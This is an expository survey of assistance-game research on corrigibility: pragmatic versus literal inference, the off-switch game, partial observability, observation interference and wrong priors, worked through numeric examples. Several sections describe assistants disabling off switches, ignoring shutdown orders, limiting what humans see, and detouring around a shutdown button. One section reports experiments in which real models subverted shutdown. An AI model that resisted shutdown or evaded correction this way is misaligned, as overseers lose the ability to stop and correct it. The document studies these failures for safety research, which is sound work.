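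The true-θ reading also counts as optimal some assistants that nobody would call good at their job. A machine that makes only espresso, regardless of who is using it, is optimal for Ana but useless to her latte-drinking neighbour. The policy that is best for the true θ is more useful as a benchmark than as a definition of optimal play. No pair of policies can earn more reward on average, so the shortfall from this benchmark measures how much reward is lost because the assistant doesn't know θ.

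Now suppose Ana and the assistant start from different priors. Ana knows her own θ, so her prior matters mainly because she uses it to guess what the assistant believes. She thinks the assistant started at 50% for espresso, but it started at 5%. She presses espresso once, expects the assistant to be 90% sure, and lets it choose the next morning's cup. It is only 32% sure, so it makes her a latte.

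The formal game rules this case out by giving both players the same P₀. Without a shared prior, there is no single expected reward for a pair of policies to maximize, and Ana and the assistant may each follow their half of a different pair, one that is optimal under their own prior. The latte poses no problem for the own-beliefs reading. Under the actual-human reading, whether it is optimal depends on how many customers actually like espresso best, which belongs with the later discussion of wrong priors.

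Fisac and colleagues assume that the human can compute the robot's belief or infer it from what the robot does, and they treat her errors about it as noise in her choices. This is reasonable if she sees the unwanted latte, since a second press takes the assistant to 81%. But once she knows that its prior favors latte, she has a reason to exaggerate. She might press espresso on a morning when she wants no coffee, to move the assistant's belief. The assistant's model, in which people press the button for the drink they want, would then be wrong.

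### Literal and pragmatic inference

A *literal* assistant assumes, as IRL does, that the human acts as if nobody were watching. A *pragmatic* assistant assumes that she chose her action partly to inform it. The term "pragmatic" comes from linguistics, where a pragmatic listener considers why the speaker said one thing rather than another. A human who chooses her actions to be informative is called *pedagogic*, or teaching.

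The human's best action and the assistant's best interpretation of it depend on each other, so Fisac and colleagues look for a pair in which each is best given the other. Their human is noisily rational, and the value of each of her actions includes its effect on the assistant's belief. The assistant updates that belief using her choice probabilities. Fisac and colleagues therefore solve for the action values and the belief update together, working backwards from the end of the game.

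One test of this used a simulated kitchen. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toasted bread but no spinach, and salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. Only the robot can purée or toast. In one scenario the human wants soup but the robot initially expects salad, and at her second turn she waits. A literal robot learns too little from this to stop expecting salad. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach by now, so it makes soup. The human acts the same way with both robots, so the outcomes differ only because the robots interpret her actions differently.

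With four recipes and a fairly reliable human (β = 5), the pragmatic robot and the teaching human cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal robot and a human who acts as if alone. With a very unreliable human (β = 1), the rates were 29% and 24%. The simulated human always behaved as the robot assumed, so these results measure the benefit of pragmatic inference when that assumption holds.

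Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which assistant does better when its assumption about how the human behaves is wrong. In their example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and has to work out whether walking on the grass is too by watching someone walk to a goal. If the grass is allowed, a person who acts as if alone takes each route equally often, while a person who is teaching the robot always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

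Suppose the grass is allowed 80% of the time and the robot knows this. A literal robot that sees someone on the pavement weighs 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 against 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so it still thinks the grass is probably allowed. It guesses "allowed" whatever it sees, and is right 80% of the time. A pragmatic robot that sees someone on the pavement infers that the grass is forbidden.

| Share of correct guesses | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
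|---|---|---|
| Human acts as if alone | 80% | 60% |
| Human teaches | 80% | 100% |

Milli and Dragan prove that the order is the same in every game with a shared payoff. Call the payoff U(human, robot).

U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(alone, literal) ≥ U(alone, pragmatic)

The left-hand step holds because the pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a teaching human. The right-hand step holds because the literal robot is the best response to a human who acts as if alone. The middle step assumes only that a human who teaches a literal robot does no worse than if she acted as if alone. She can be irrational in any other way. So mistaking a teacher for someone acting alone is never worse than the opposite mistake.

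The pragmatic robot can still be the better choice. In the grass example, it is right 60% + 40% × q of the time, where q is the chance that the human is teaching, and it beats the literal robot when q is above one half. The proof supports literal inference for a designer who wants to limit the damage in the worse case, or who doubts that people teach.

Milli and Dragan found more reason for doubt in data from an experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. Sixty online participants walked through grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. Half the design paid participants only for their own points. In the other half, participants also earned whatever a learner scored after seeing their path, and they tended to visit several safe colours and loop over them. As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did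 significantly worse with people acting for themselves than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Even when people were teaching, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though not significantly.

One reason is that not everyone who is asked to teach does so. The literal model fitted 30% of people better than the pedagogic model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways that the mixture misses. Including the mixture in the pragmatic robot's model of people did not improve its performance.

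A human model that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring what people want. Milli and Dragan give an example with nine choices made by two types of people. Type A chose action x₁ twice and x₂ once, and type B chose x₂ twice and x₃ four times. One model has these frequencies exactly right. Another swaps type B's two frequencies, so it predicts the choices worse. Both models identify the type correctly from x₁ and x₃, so they differ only on x₂. With an even prior over types, the accurate model gives A and B equal probability after x₂. The inaccurate one gives B a probability of two thirds, which matches the data, since two of the three x₂ choices came from type B. The inaccurate model does better because type B made six of the nine choices, so the even prior was also wrong and the two errors cancel. With a prior of two thirds for type B, the accurate model would have given the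 same answer.

### A literal assistant that the human cannot steer

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue against literal inference on grounds other than accuracy. In their block-building game, the L needs two more blocks, one on top and one at the side, in either order, while the other shape needs both at the side. The person places the first block and the robot places the second. Each correct block adds 1 to their shared reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

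Let b be the robot's starting belief in the other shape. A person who wants that shape always chooses the side, and one who wants the L chooses it half the time if she acts as if alone. A side block is therefore at most twice as likely from someone who wants the other shape, and the odds on that shape can at most double, from b : (1 − b) to 2b : (1 − b). As a probability, the new belief is

2b / (2b + 1 − b) = 2b / (1 + b).

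A side block can raise the robot's belief that she doesn't want the L from 0.1 to at most 0.18, from 0.2 to at most 0.33, and from 1/3 to at most 0.5. A robot that starts below 1/3 therefore still completes the L after a side block. Putting her block on top instead would only make the robot certain that she wants the L. Assuming that she is more rational doesn't raise these limits, since even a perfectly rational person who wants the L and acts alone has no reason to prefer the top.

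The same cap applies whenever every best move for her goal is also a best move for a rival goal. If her goal has k best moves and the rival goal has m, seeing one of the shared moves multiplies the robot's odds on her goal over the rival by at most m/k. When k = m, the move doesn't help the robot tell the two goals apart.

The remedy is to reason two steps further, starting from the literal robot but supposing that it sometimes makes mistakes, and more often when it is unsure. The first step is to model a person who anticipates how this robot will react. The second is to build a robot that assumes it is dealing with that person.

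With b = 0.2 and a literal robot whose own β is 1, the robot is unsure which shape the person wants after a side block, and adds another side block 34% of the time. After a top block it knows that she wants the L, and adds a second top block 12% of the time. A person who wants the L can then expect a total of 1.76 from starting at the top and 1.32 from starting at the side. A person who wants the other shape can expect 0.68 from the side and −0.24 from the top. This breaks the tie, so a rational person's side block can only mean that she wants the other shape, however small b is.

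The signal depends on the imagined literal robot being fallible. If that robot always gave its best response, a person who wanted the L would get 2 from either move, so the tie would return and neither move would signal anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculate that when b is below 1/3, the difference between the two moves shrinks exponentially as the imagined robot becomes more reliable. The pragmatic robot then has to assume that the human is correspondingly more rational before it can rely on the signal.

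This single round of extra reasoning provably gives an optimal pair in *action-separable* games. In these games, every goal must have at least one best move for the anticipating human, and none of those moves may be best for another goal. A pair who uses these moves must also earn as much reward as it would if the robot had known θ from the start. No pair can earn more than that, so the pair is optimal, and the pair reading and the true-θ reading agree in these games. Checking the conditions and finding the policies takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of each player's actions.

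The paperclip game is outside the class because it has infinitely many values of θ but only three human moves, and because at θ = 0.49 the human gives up a little of her own output to be understood. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games where one move is best for several goals to later work. They tested their method by computing beliefs in the block game, without human participants.

They answer Milli and Dragan by arguing that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, whether or not its human model is accurate, and so gives people more control over the outcome. The block game shows the downside of that control. With b = 0.2 as the correct prior, the average rewards are as follows.

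| Average reward | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human acts as if alone | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Human teaches | 1.6 | 2 |

This is the order Milli and Dragan proved. The pragmatic robot loses when someone who wants the L happens to put her block at the side without thinking about the robot. For b = 0.2, it does better on average if more than half of people teach. For b = 0.01, about 98% of people need to teach for it to do better.

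The literal robot's average combines unequal outcomes, though. Everyone who wants the L gets 2, while everyone who wants the other shape gets 0 and can do nothing about it. With the pragmatic robot, anyone who has learned how it responds can get either shape. If people act as if alone and b = 0.2 is correct, the literal robot still does better under the actual-human reading, because that reading takes people's present habits as fixed and ignores what they could achieve if they tried to steer the robot.

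## When an uncertain assistant lets itself be switched off

Russell claims that a machine uncertain about human preferences will let people switch it off. The argument comes from a small assistance game with an off switch. If the claim holds in general, optimal play already includes accepting correction, so a definition of alignment based on optimal play needs no separate rule about shutdown.

### What corrigibility requires

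Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. It must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, or at least report the damage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, so any new system it builds has to be corrigible too.

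Most goals give an agent reasons to resist being switched off. An agent that maximizes a score usually expects to score more if it keeps running with the same goal. Even if it learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, it will judge any change to that goal by the one it has now.

Giving the agent a score for shutting down when someone presses the button is the obvious remedy, but it can give the agent a reason to prevent or provoke the press. Suppose that finishing its job scores 10, that the programmers will press the button with probability one half, and that the agent can either prevent the press or bring it about by giving up 1 point. If shutting down scores 0, the agent averages 5 by leaving the button alone and 9 by preventing the press. If shutting down scores 20, it averages 15 by leaving the button alone and 19 by provoking the press. If shutting down scores 10,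 either kind of interference lowers its score, but the agent is also indifferent to whether the button works and would not give up any points to repair it.

Elliott Thornley proved a general version of this in 2024. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates it, the theorem covers agents that have consistent preferences and care only about the results of their choices, not about whether they tampered with the button. Such an agent will prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one.

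*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Nobody designed these models to play an assistance game, so the experiments are evidence that models can resist shutdown, but they don't test whether the game would prevent it.

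Soares and colleagues considered making the agent uncertain about its goal, and rejected the idea. They imagine an agent that must maximize people's internal satisfaction without knowing what produces it. Its programmers expect that they can stop it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it resists being turned off because that would stop it drugging them. It is unsure which drug works best, but it does not doubt the programmers' mistaken description of its goal. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the human's decision to press the switch is evidence about the reward.

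### Act, wait or switch off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a single decision by an assistant considering an action worth U to the human. She knows U, but the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant can act at once, bypassing her, for example by disabling its off switch. It can tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the assistant off. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0. Both players receive the same reward.

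| Assistant's choice | Reward if she would switch it off | Reward if she would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and switches the assistant off when U is negative. Waiting therefore earns max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. For every possible U, this is at least as much as acting earns, which is U, and at least as much as switching off earns, which is 0. What holds for every U also holds on average, so

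E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

This is the first half of Theorem 1. If the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the best alternative. The second half is that waiting is strictly better if the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative, because waiting avoids the loss from acting when U is negative and still allows the gain from acting when U is positive.

The advantage of waiting over the better alternative is the assistant's incentive to keep its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it Δ (delta). With a rational human,

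Δ = min{ Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] }.

The first quantity in the brackets is the expected harm that she prevents, and the second is the expected benefit that she allows.

Suppose Ana's assistant is considering throwing out a box of old papers. It thinks there is a 70% chance that she wants them gone, which would make throwing them out worth 10, and a 30% chance that she treasures them, which would make it worth −20. Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, because she stops the assistant if she treasures the papers. The difference, Δ, is 6, which is the expected harm that she prevents.

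The assistant would also give up as much as 6 in reward to repair a broken switch. It therefore meets Soares and colleagues' requirement about repairs without a separate rule, as long as the repair reduces its reward by less than 6.

The assistant has this incentive only because Ana's decision depends on U. Suppose instead that the switch goes off at random 30% of the time. Waiting then earns 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, which is less than the 1 from acting, so the assistant would rather disable the switch. Ana also stops the assistant 30% of the time, but only when it is about to do harm.

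Theorem 1 supports the pair reading of optimal play, in which the human and the assistant each follow their half of the best pair of policies. The human in that pair makes no mistakes, so an optimal assistant can always wait for her decision. The readings based on a human's actual behaviour, or on the assistant's model of it, allow for human mistakes. Under the true-θ reading, the assistant acts as if it knew U, so waiting is at best as good as the better of acting and switching off.

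### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose that Ana gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the box contains. Waiting earns

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e.

This exceeds the value of 1 from acting as long as e is below 6/13 (about 46%). The assistant is so unsure that it can defer to someone whose judgment is only slightly better than a coin toss. The limit on e falls as the assistant becomes more confident.

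| Probability that she wants the papers gone | Acting earns | Waiting earns, if she never errs | Assistant waits while her error rate is below | Otherwise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 33% | switches itself off |
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% | acts |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | acts |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | acts |

When the assistant is 99% sure that its action is good, the expected harm that the human can prevent is only 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, while each percentage point in her error rate lowers the expected payoff by about 0.1. An assistant that is certain gains nothing from her answer. By a corollary to Theorem 1, waiting is then optimal only if the human is rational, and even then it only ties with the best alternative.

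A fixed error rate ignores how much is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a noisily rational human, who allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)),

where β is her reliability, as before. (Their paper uses β for the reverse, so that a higher value means more error.) With β = 0.1, Ana lets the assistant throw out unwanted papers 73% of the time and treasured ones 12% of the time. Waiting then earns about 4.4, which is still well above 1.

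Theorem 2 gives Δ for any such policy π when the assistant's belief about U is Gaussian, or bell-shaped, with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is the slope of the human's policy, or how quickly the probability that she allows the action rises with its value. C is a correction, in which she overrules the assistant's best guess by switching it off when μ is positive or letting it act when μ is negative.

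The formula follows from Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian variables. When μ is positive, the best alternative to waiting is to act, so Δ = E[Uπ(U)] − μ. The lemma gives E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)], so Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − μ(1 − E[π(U)]), where 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that she switches the assistant off. The case of negative μ works the same way, with switching off as the alternative.

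The term |μ| × Pr(C) is what the assistant would expect to lose if her corrections were unrelated to U. The other term is what it gains because they do depend on U. That gain grows with the assistant's uncertainty, σ², and with how closely her choices follow U. For a noisily rational human, the slope of π(U) is β × π(U) × (1 − π(U)), so the assistant has little reason to wait if she is unreliable or gives nearly the same answer whatever U is. If the average slope is negative, so that she tends to stop good actions more than bad ones, the assistant should never wait.

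Suppose μ is 1 and the human errs at a fixed rate. Her policy then jumps at U = 0, and its average slope is the size of the jump times the belief's density at 0.

| Assistant's σ | Her error rate | σ² × average slope | \|μ\| × Pr(C) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 3.97 | 0.46 | 3.51 |
| 10 | 10% | 3.18 | 0.47 | 2.71 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.19 | 0.23 | −0.03 |

An error rate of 10% hardly matters to the uncertain assistant, but it is enough to make the confident one bypass her.

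An assistant should sometimes ignore a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler can neither tell whether something is wrong with its driving nor respond sensibly. They conclude that the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. Ignoring the toddler is both optimal play and sensible. But the formula contains only numbers and no information about who the human is, so an assistant that is sure enough of itself will treat a competent adult in the same way. Theorem 2 is therefore evidence against deriving deference from optimal play, because it makes deference depend on how confident the assistant happens to be. Having a designer choose that confidence also has drawbacks.

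Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limitation, which is that the human's decision is the only source of information about U in their game. If the assistant had another source, it might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

### Learning from stated preferences

In the off-switch game, the assistant's belief about U is given. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add the step in which the assistant forms that belief. The human first sends a message listing choices such as "I prefer a risotto with this much butter to one with that much". The assistant uses the list to estimate her utility function, with a margin of uncertainty, and then compares a new option with the one she has now. It can adopt the new option, keep the old one or let her decide. Benavoli and colleagues count the off switch as disabled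 if letting her decide is not optimal.

The human is boundedly rational. In one version, random noise affects her choices, and in the other, she cannot tell two options apart when their values are too close.

| Human | Assistant is uncertain about her utility | Assistant is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Deferring is always optimal | Deferring ties with the best alternative |
| Boundedly rational | Deferring is optimal if its expected value is high enough | Deferring is never optimal |

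The pattern is the same as in the original game, so the original result does not depend on the assistant being given its belief. When the human can make mistakes, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the assistant to defer.

Any penalty for communication breaks the tie between deferring and not deferring. An assistant that is certain of the human's preferences then never defers, even if she is rational, because it would incur the penalty and learn nothing from her answer. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a human who values the off switch should not penalize the assistant for consulting her.

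In each of 1,000 simulations, an assistant learned a human's utility from 30 noisy preferences. An assistant that used only its single best estimate of that utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred to the human. Three assistants that tracked their uncertainty did defer, and they differed little from one another although each calculated uncertainty in a different way. This is a practical argument against training an assistant on a reward model that outputs one number without a margin of error.

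People who compare answers from a language model often have to choose one, even if they cannot rank the two, so they may choose differently on different days. In a later paper, Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who does this will look boundedly rational to the assistant, which is then no longer guaranteed to defer to her. They propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable.

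### When the human knows less than the assistant

Theorem 1 also assumes that the human knows the value of what the assistant plans to do. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption but still assume that the human is rational and shares a reward with the assistant.

In their example, someone asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to work only on version 1.0 (legacy code) or only on version 2.0 (modern code), and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following.

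| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, she learns nothing about the code from its waiting. With version 1.0, allowing it would earn (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. With version 2.0, allowing it earns (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The average reward is 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code at once and asks the human first only when the code is modern. She then knows that any code she is asked about is modern, and she allows it only on version 2.0. The payoffs in the four cases are 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 7/4. Garber and colleagues prove that no pair of policies does better. An optimal assistant therefore sometimes acts without giving a rational human the chance to stop it.

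If the assistant knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, some optimal pair has the assistant always wait. In the opposite case, where the human knows nothing relevant that the assistant doesn't, some optimal pair has the assistant never wait. Between these extremes, the assistant does not always wait more often as the human learns more.

In a variant, the operating system may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code may be of type A or type B. The six combinations are equally likely.

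| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait. She allows the code only on 2.0, and the average reward is 1. If she sees the full number, always waiting would earn 7/6, because she would also allow the code on 1.1. But the assistant can earn 4/3 by running type A at once and waiting only with type B. When it waits, she refuses on 1.0 and agrees otherwise. The assistant asks less often when she has better information because selective questions are then more useful to her.

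If the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which it always waits. In the first example, she could then allow the code only where it works, for an average reward of 2. But if the assistant can send only limited messages, optimal play can have it wait less often than if it could send none.

These results count against assuming that optimal play leads to deference, and they don't depend on the human making errors or the assistant being mistaken. They don't show that bypassing the human is harmful, since her payoff in the game is higher when the assistant does so. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoff may leave out some of what she wants, in which case an assistant that avoids shutdown to raise it is concerning.

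The same difference in knowledge affects what the assistant lets the human see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that an optimal assistant must sometimes limit the human's observations, even if she plays optimally and the assistant could achieve the same immediate effect without doing so. For example, it may hide options that it knows won't work if it has no other way to tell her. If she plays optimally, the assistant never needs to do this when it has no private information or can tell her everything it knows. If she makes mistakes, it may also limit what she sees because she may choose better from a short summary than from the full details.

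Emmons and colleagues call this interference, not deception. A human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs about how likely things are. But knowing the policy is a demanding condition, and a human who doesn't know it may approve a plan based on what the assistant chose to show her. So optimal play doesn't imply Soares and colleagues' ban on manipulating and deceiving the programmers, even when the assistant keeps its off switch.

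### More than one round

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) changes three assumptions of the off-switch game one at a time: that it lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that consulting her carries no penalty.

Suppose that the game lasts 100 rounds and the assistant has two possible actions. It proposes one, and the human tells it to shut off. The assistant correctly infers that this action is worse than shutting off, but it has learned nothing about the other. It can skip a round without losing anything, so the optimal assistant ignores the command, stays on and proposes the other action in the next round. Giving the human a third answer, which means "don't do that, but stay on", fixes this. If the human still says "shut off", the assistant has no reason to stay on.

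Human error causes more trouble over many rounds because the human has to judge long plans with many branches, which is hard. The assistant knows this, so it trusts her verdicts less. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking her only about small, simple steps. A commenter on their post objected that small steps can also be hard to judge. Someone who approves each bit that a computer sends over the internet makes tiny decisions without understanding their consequences.

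Asking about every step also takes up her time, so an optimal assistant asks only when the answer is worth more than the interruption, as in the coffee example. It will sometimes act on a guess without asking, though it may still shut off if she tells it to. Freedman and Gleave doubt that this is a serious fault, since a robot that asked before picking up each mug would be useless.

Freedman and Gleave propose treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and working out which near misses are safe. In their examples, the assistants that fail to be corrigible mostly pause, skip a round or fall back on cautious behaviour, and are unlikely to carry out the action that the human rejected. These examples suggest that failures of deference can be mild, but they don't put a limit on how bad one could be.

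### Giving the shutdown command priority

The alternative is to require deference directly. Soares and colleagues' first condition for a shutdown button, which Nayebi (2026) paraphrases as "Shutdown when asked", applies even when the agent is confident. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a formal variant called shutdown instructability and prove that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour and avoids harm to the user.

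Benavoli and colleagues show how an assistance game can require the assistant to obey a shutdown command. An ordinary penalty for ignoring the command is not enough, because a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh it. They therefore give the command strict priority, so the assistant considers the rest of the human's preferences only to choose among options that obey it.

An assistant with this priority will obey the toddler in the driverless car, unless its designers also specify whose commands count. It will also sometimes serve the human less well than it could. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and colleagues that when the human is imperfectly rational, an assistant that acts on the preferences it has inferred can do better for her than one that follows her literal instructions.

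In the example of the box of papers, suppose the assistant is 99% sure that Ana wants the papers gone, and that she answers wrongly 5% of the time. By the assistant's estimate, acting earns 9.7, while asking first and obeying her answer earns 9.4, so the rule leaves her 0.3 worse off. But if the assistant should be only 70% sure, acting earns 1 and asking first earns 6.35.

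## When the prior over rewards is wrong

In the formal game, chance draws θ from a prior that both players know, so the assistant's starting probabilities are correct by definition. Ana's favourite drink isn't drawn from a known prior, so whoever builds the assistant has to choose the probabilities it starts with. A bad choice may only slow the assistant down, but it can also leave the assistant certain of something false. The assistant may then ignore Ana's corrections, even though it is playing optimally given what it believes.

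### What a correct prior would be

A prior could count as right if it matches a real population, as when the 60% for latte matches the customers in Ana's neighbourhood. Laidlaw and colleagues built their Minecraft game this way. The program picks each blueprint from a dataset of houses, and they trained the assistant on some of the houses and tested it on others. Success on the unseen houses shows that the assistant has learned something about houses of that kind, but not how it would do with a player who wants to build a ship.

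Ana also belongs to many populations. Suppose she is 25, and only 20% of customers under thirty like lattes best. Then 60% and 20% are both correct for groups she belongs to, and the definition of the game doesn't specify which to use as the prior. The narrower group is more informative about her, but if the designer keeps narrowing it, only Ana is left, and the right prior for her alone is 0 or 1.

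Another standard is calibration. An assistant is calibrated if, for example, it is right in 86% of the cases in which it is 86% sure. The coffee assistant is calibrated if its 60% matches the customers and they press the button for their favourite nine times in ten. Out of 100 customers, 42 then press espresso on the first morning, and 36 of those 42 (86%) really like espresso best. An assistant that takes age into account can also be calibrated, although it gives Ana different probabilities. Calibration therefore describes an assistant's record over many people and doesn't single out one correct prior for each of them.

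The weakest requirement on the prior is that it gives the true θ a probability above zero. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that if this holds and the assistant's model of the human is right, the assistant's average estimate of θ approaches the true value as it learns from more of the person's orders.

A repeated game can also do without a prior. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do this by measuring the players against the best fixed pair of policies for the particular sequence of wishes that occurs. However, the assistant then has to see the reward after every round. That might be reasonable for a coffee machine with a rating button, but it is less so for advice whose value becomes clear only years later.

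*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to the whole approach. It argues that a prior over reward functions already contains assumptions about what people might value, and that facts about how people behave do not establish what is worth valuing. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, it adds that if some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them, the true reward function the assistant tries to estimate does not exist. This hardly matters for choosing drinks, but if the objection is right about weightier choices, such as those between liberty and equality, there is no true θ for a prior to include.

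### Poor weights and zero weights

An assistant can recover from a prior that gives the truth too little weight. Someone who likes espresso best is nine times as likely to press espresso as someone who likes lattes best, so each espresso press multiplies the odds that the person likes espresso best by nine.

| Starting belief in espresso | After 1 press | After 2 presses | After 3 presses | After 7 presses |
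|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 86% | 98% | 99.8% | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | 8% | 45% | 88% | Over 99.99% |
| One in a million | 0.0009% | 0.008% | 0.07% | 83% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that initially gives the true reward a probability of one in a million still comes to favor it within a week, but one that starts at zero never does, because multiplying zero by nine gives zero.

A robot with a wrong prior needs evidence to correct it, and a short task may end before the robot has enough. This happened to the literal robot in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game. Their pragmatic robot can recover in a single move, but only if its prior gives the true reward a probability above zero.

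The prior may leave out the true reward altogether. Suppose Ana's favourite is a macchiato, which the machine could make, but its designer listed only latte and espresso as possible values of θ. With no button for a macchiato, she presses espresso on six mornings out of ten and latte on the other four. After 100 mornings she has pressed espresso 20 more times than latte, so the odds on espresso have grown by a factor of 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹. The assistant is now practically certain that she likes espresso best.

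In general, as evidence accumulates, the assistant's belief settles on whichever listed value predicts the person's behaviour best on average, even if that prediction is poor. Someone who liked espresso best would have pressed the espresso button about 90 times out of 100, not 60. Bayes' rule only compares the listed values with one another, so this poor fit doesn't lower the assistant's confidence.

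An assistant with an inadequate list ends up sure of itself rather than hesitant. It stops asking Ana what she wants, because no answer it considers possible would change what it makes. As the off-switch game showed, an assistant with no doubt left gains nothing by letting her decide.

### Carey's sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how an error in the prior over rewards can make the assistant ignore a shutdown command. At each step, a human recommends an action and the assistant decides whether to follow it. The assistant can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the human knows which is correct.

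The assistant has the correct prior over θ. But in 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the assistant thinks the risky option is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky option whatever the human recommends and whatever it infers about θ. The table assumes the human recommends the better option each time.

| Assistant's reward function | θ | Chance | Option taken | Reward to the human |
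|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 45% | Risky | 2 |
| Correct | 1 | 45% | Safe | 1 |
| Sign error | 0 | 5% | Risky | 2 |
| Sign error | 1 | 5% | Risky | −50 |

The average is −1.05, compared with 1.5 if there were no sign error. No other way of giving orders could make the average positive, because the last row contributes −2.5 and the other cases, where she never gets more than 2, contribute at most 1.9.

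Carey then adds a shutdown button. After the assistant starts on the risky option, but before that option has any effect, the human can order the assistant to shut down. Shutting down is worth 0. The button doesn't help. The faulty assistant expects at least 2 from carrying on and expects the human to give a wrong order occasionally, so it treats the shutdown order as a mistake.

Hard-coding the assistant to obey the shutdown order does help. If she always recommends the safe option and orders a shutdown when the assistant does otherwise, she gets 1 from a working assistant and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. She can raise the average to 1.45 by recommending the risky option when θ is 0 and letting the assistant go ahead. A working shutdown button therefore reduces the damage from the sign error to 0.05.

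The protection disappears if the assistant can reach the risky outcome by a route that avoids the button. A faulty assistant will take that route, because it knows the button would stop it and thinks stopping would be a mistake. She then loses 50 in 5% of cases, as before, and the game's expected value to her is again negative.

Two repairs to the reward function also fail. If the assistant gets a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly, and she gets nothing. If its designers instead make the reward for shutting down equal to what it expected from carrying on, it uses the detour whenever the detour has any advantage, such as letting it put the button's parts to some other use.

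The theorem that an uncertain assistant will let a rational human switch it off assumes that the value U of the assistant's plan is drawn from the distribution the assistant believes in. In Carey's game, U is 2 or −50, but the faulty assistant believes that it is 2 or 54. Both of those values are positive, so the assistant is sure the plan is good and has no reason to wait for the human, even though it is uncertain about U. The theorem still holds for the assistant's own estimates, but those estimates no longer predict what the human will get.

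This is a counterexample to defining alignment as optimal play under the own-beliefs reading. The faulty assistant plays optimally by its own mistaken reward function, yet it ignores a shutdown order and loses her 50.

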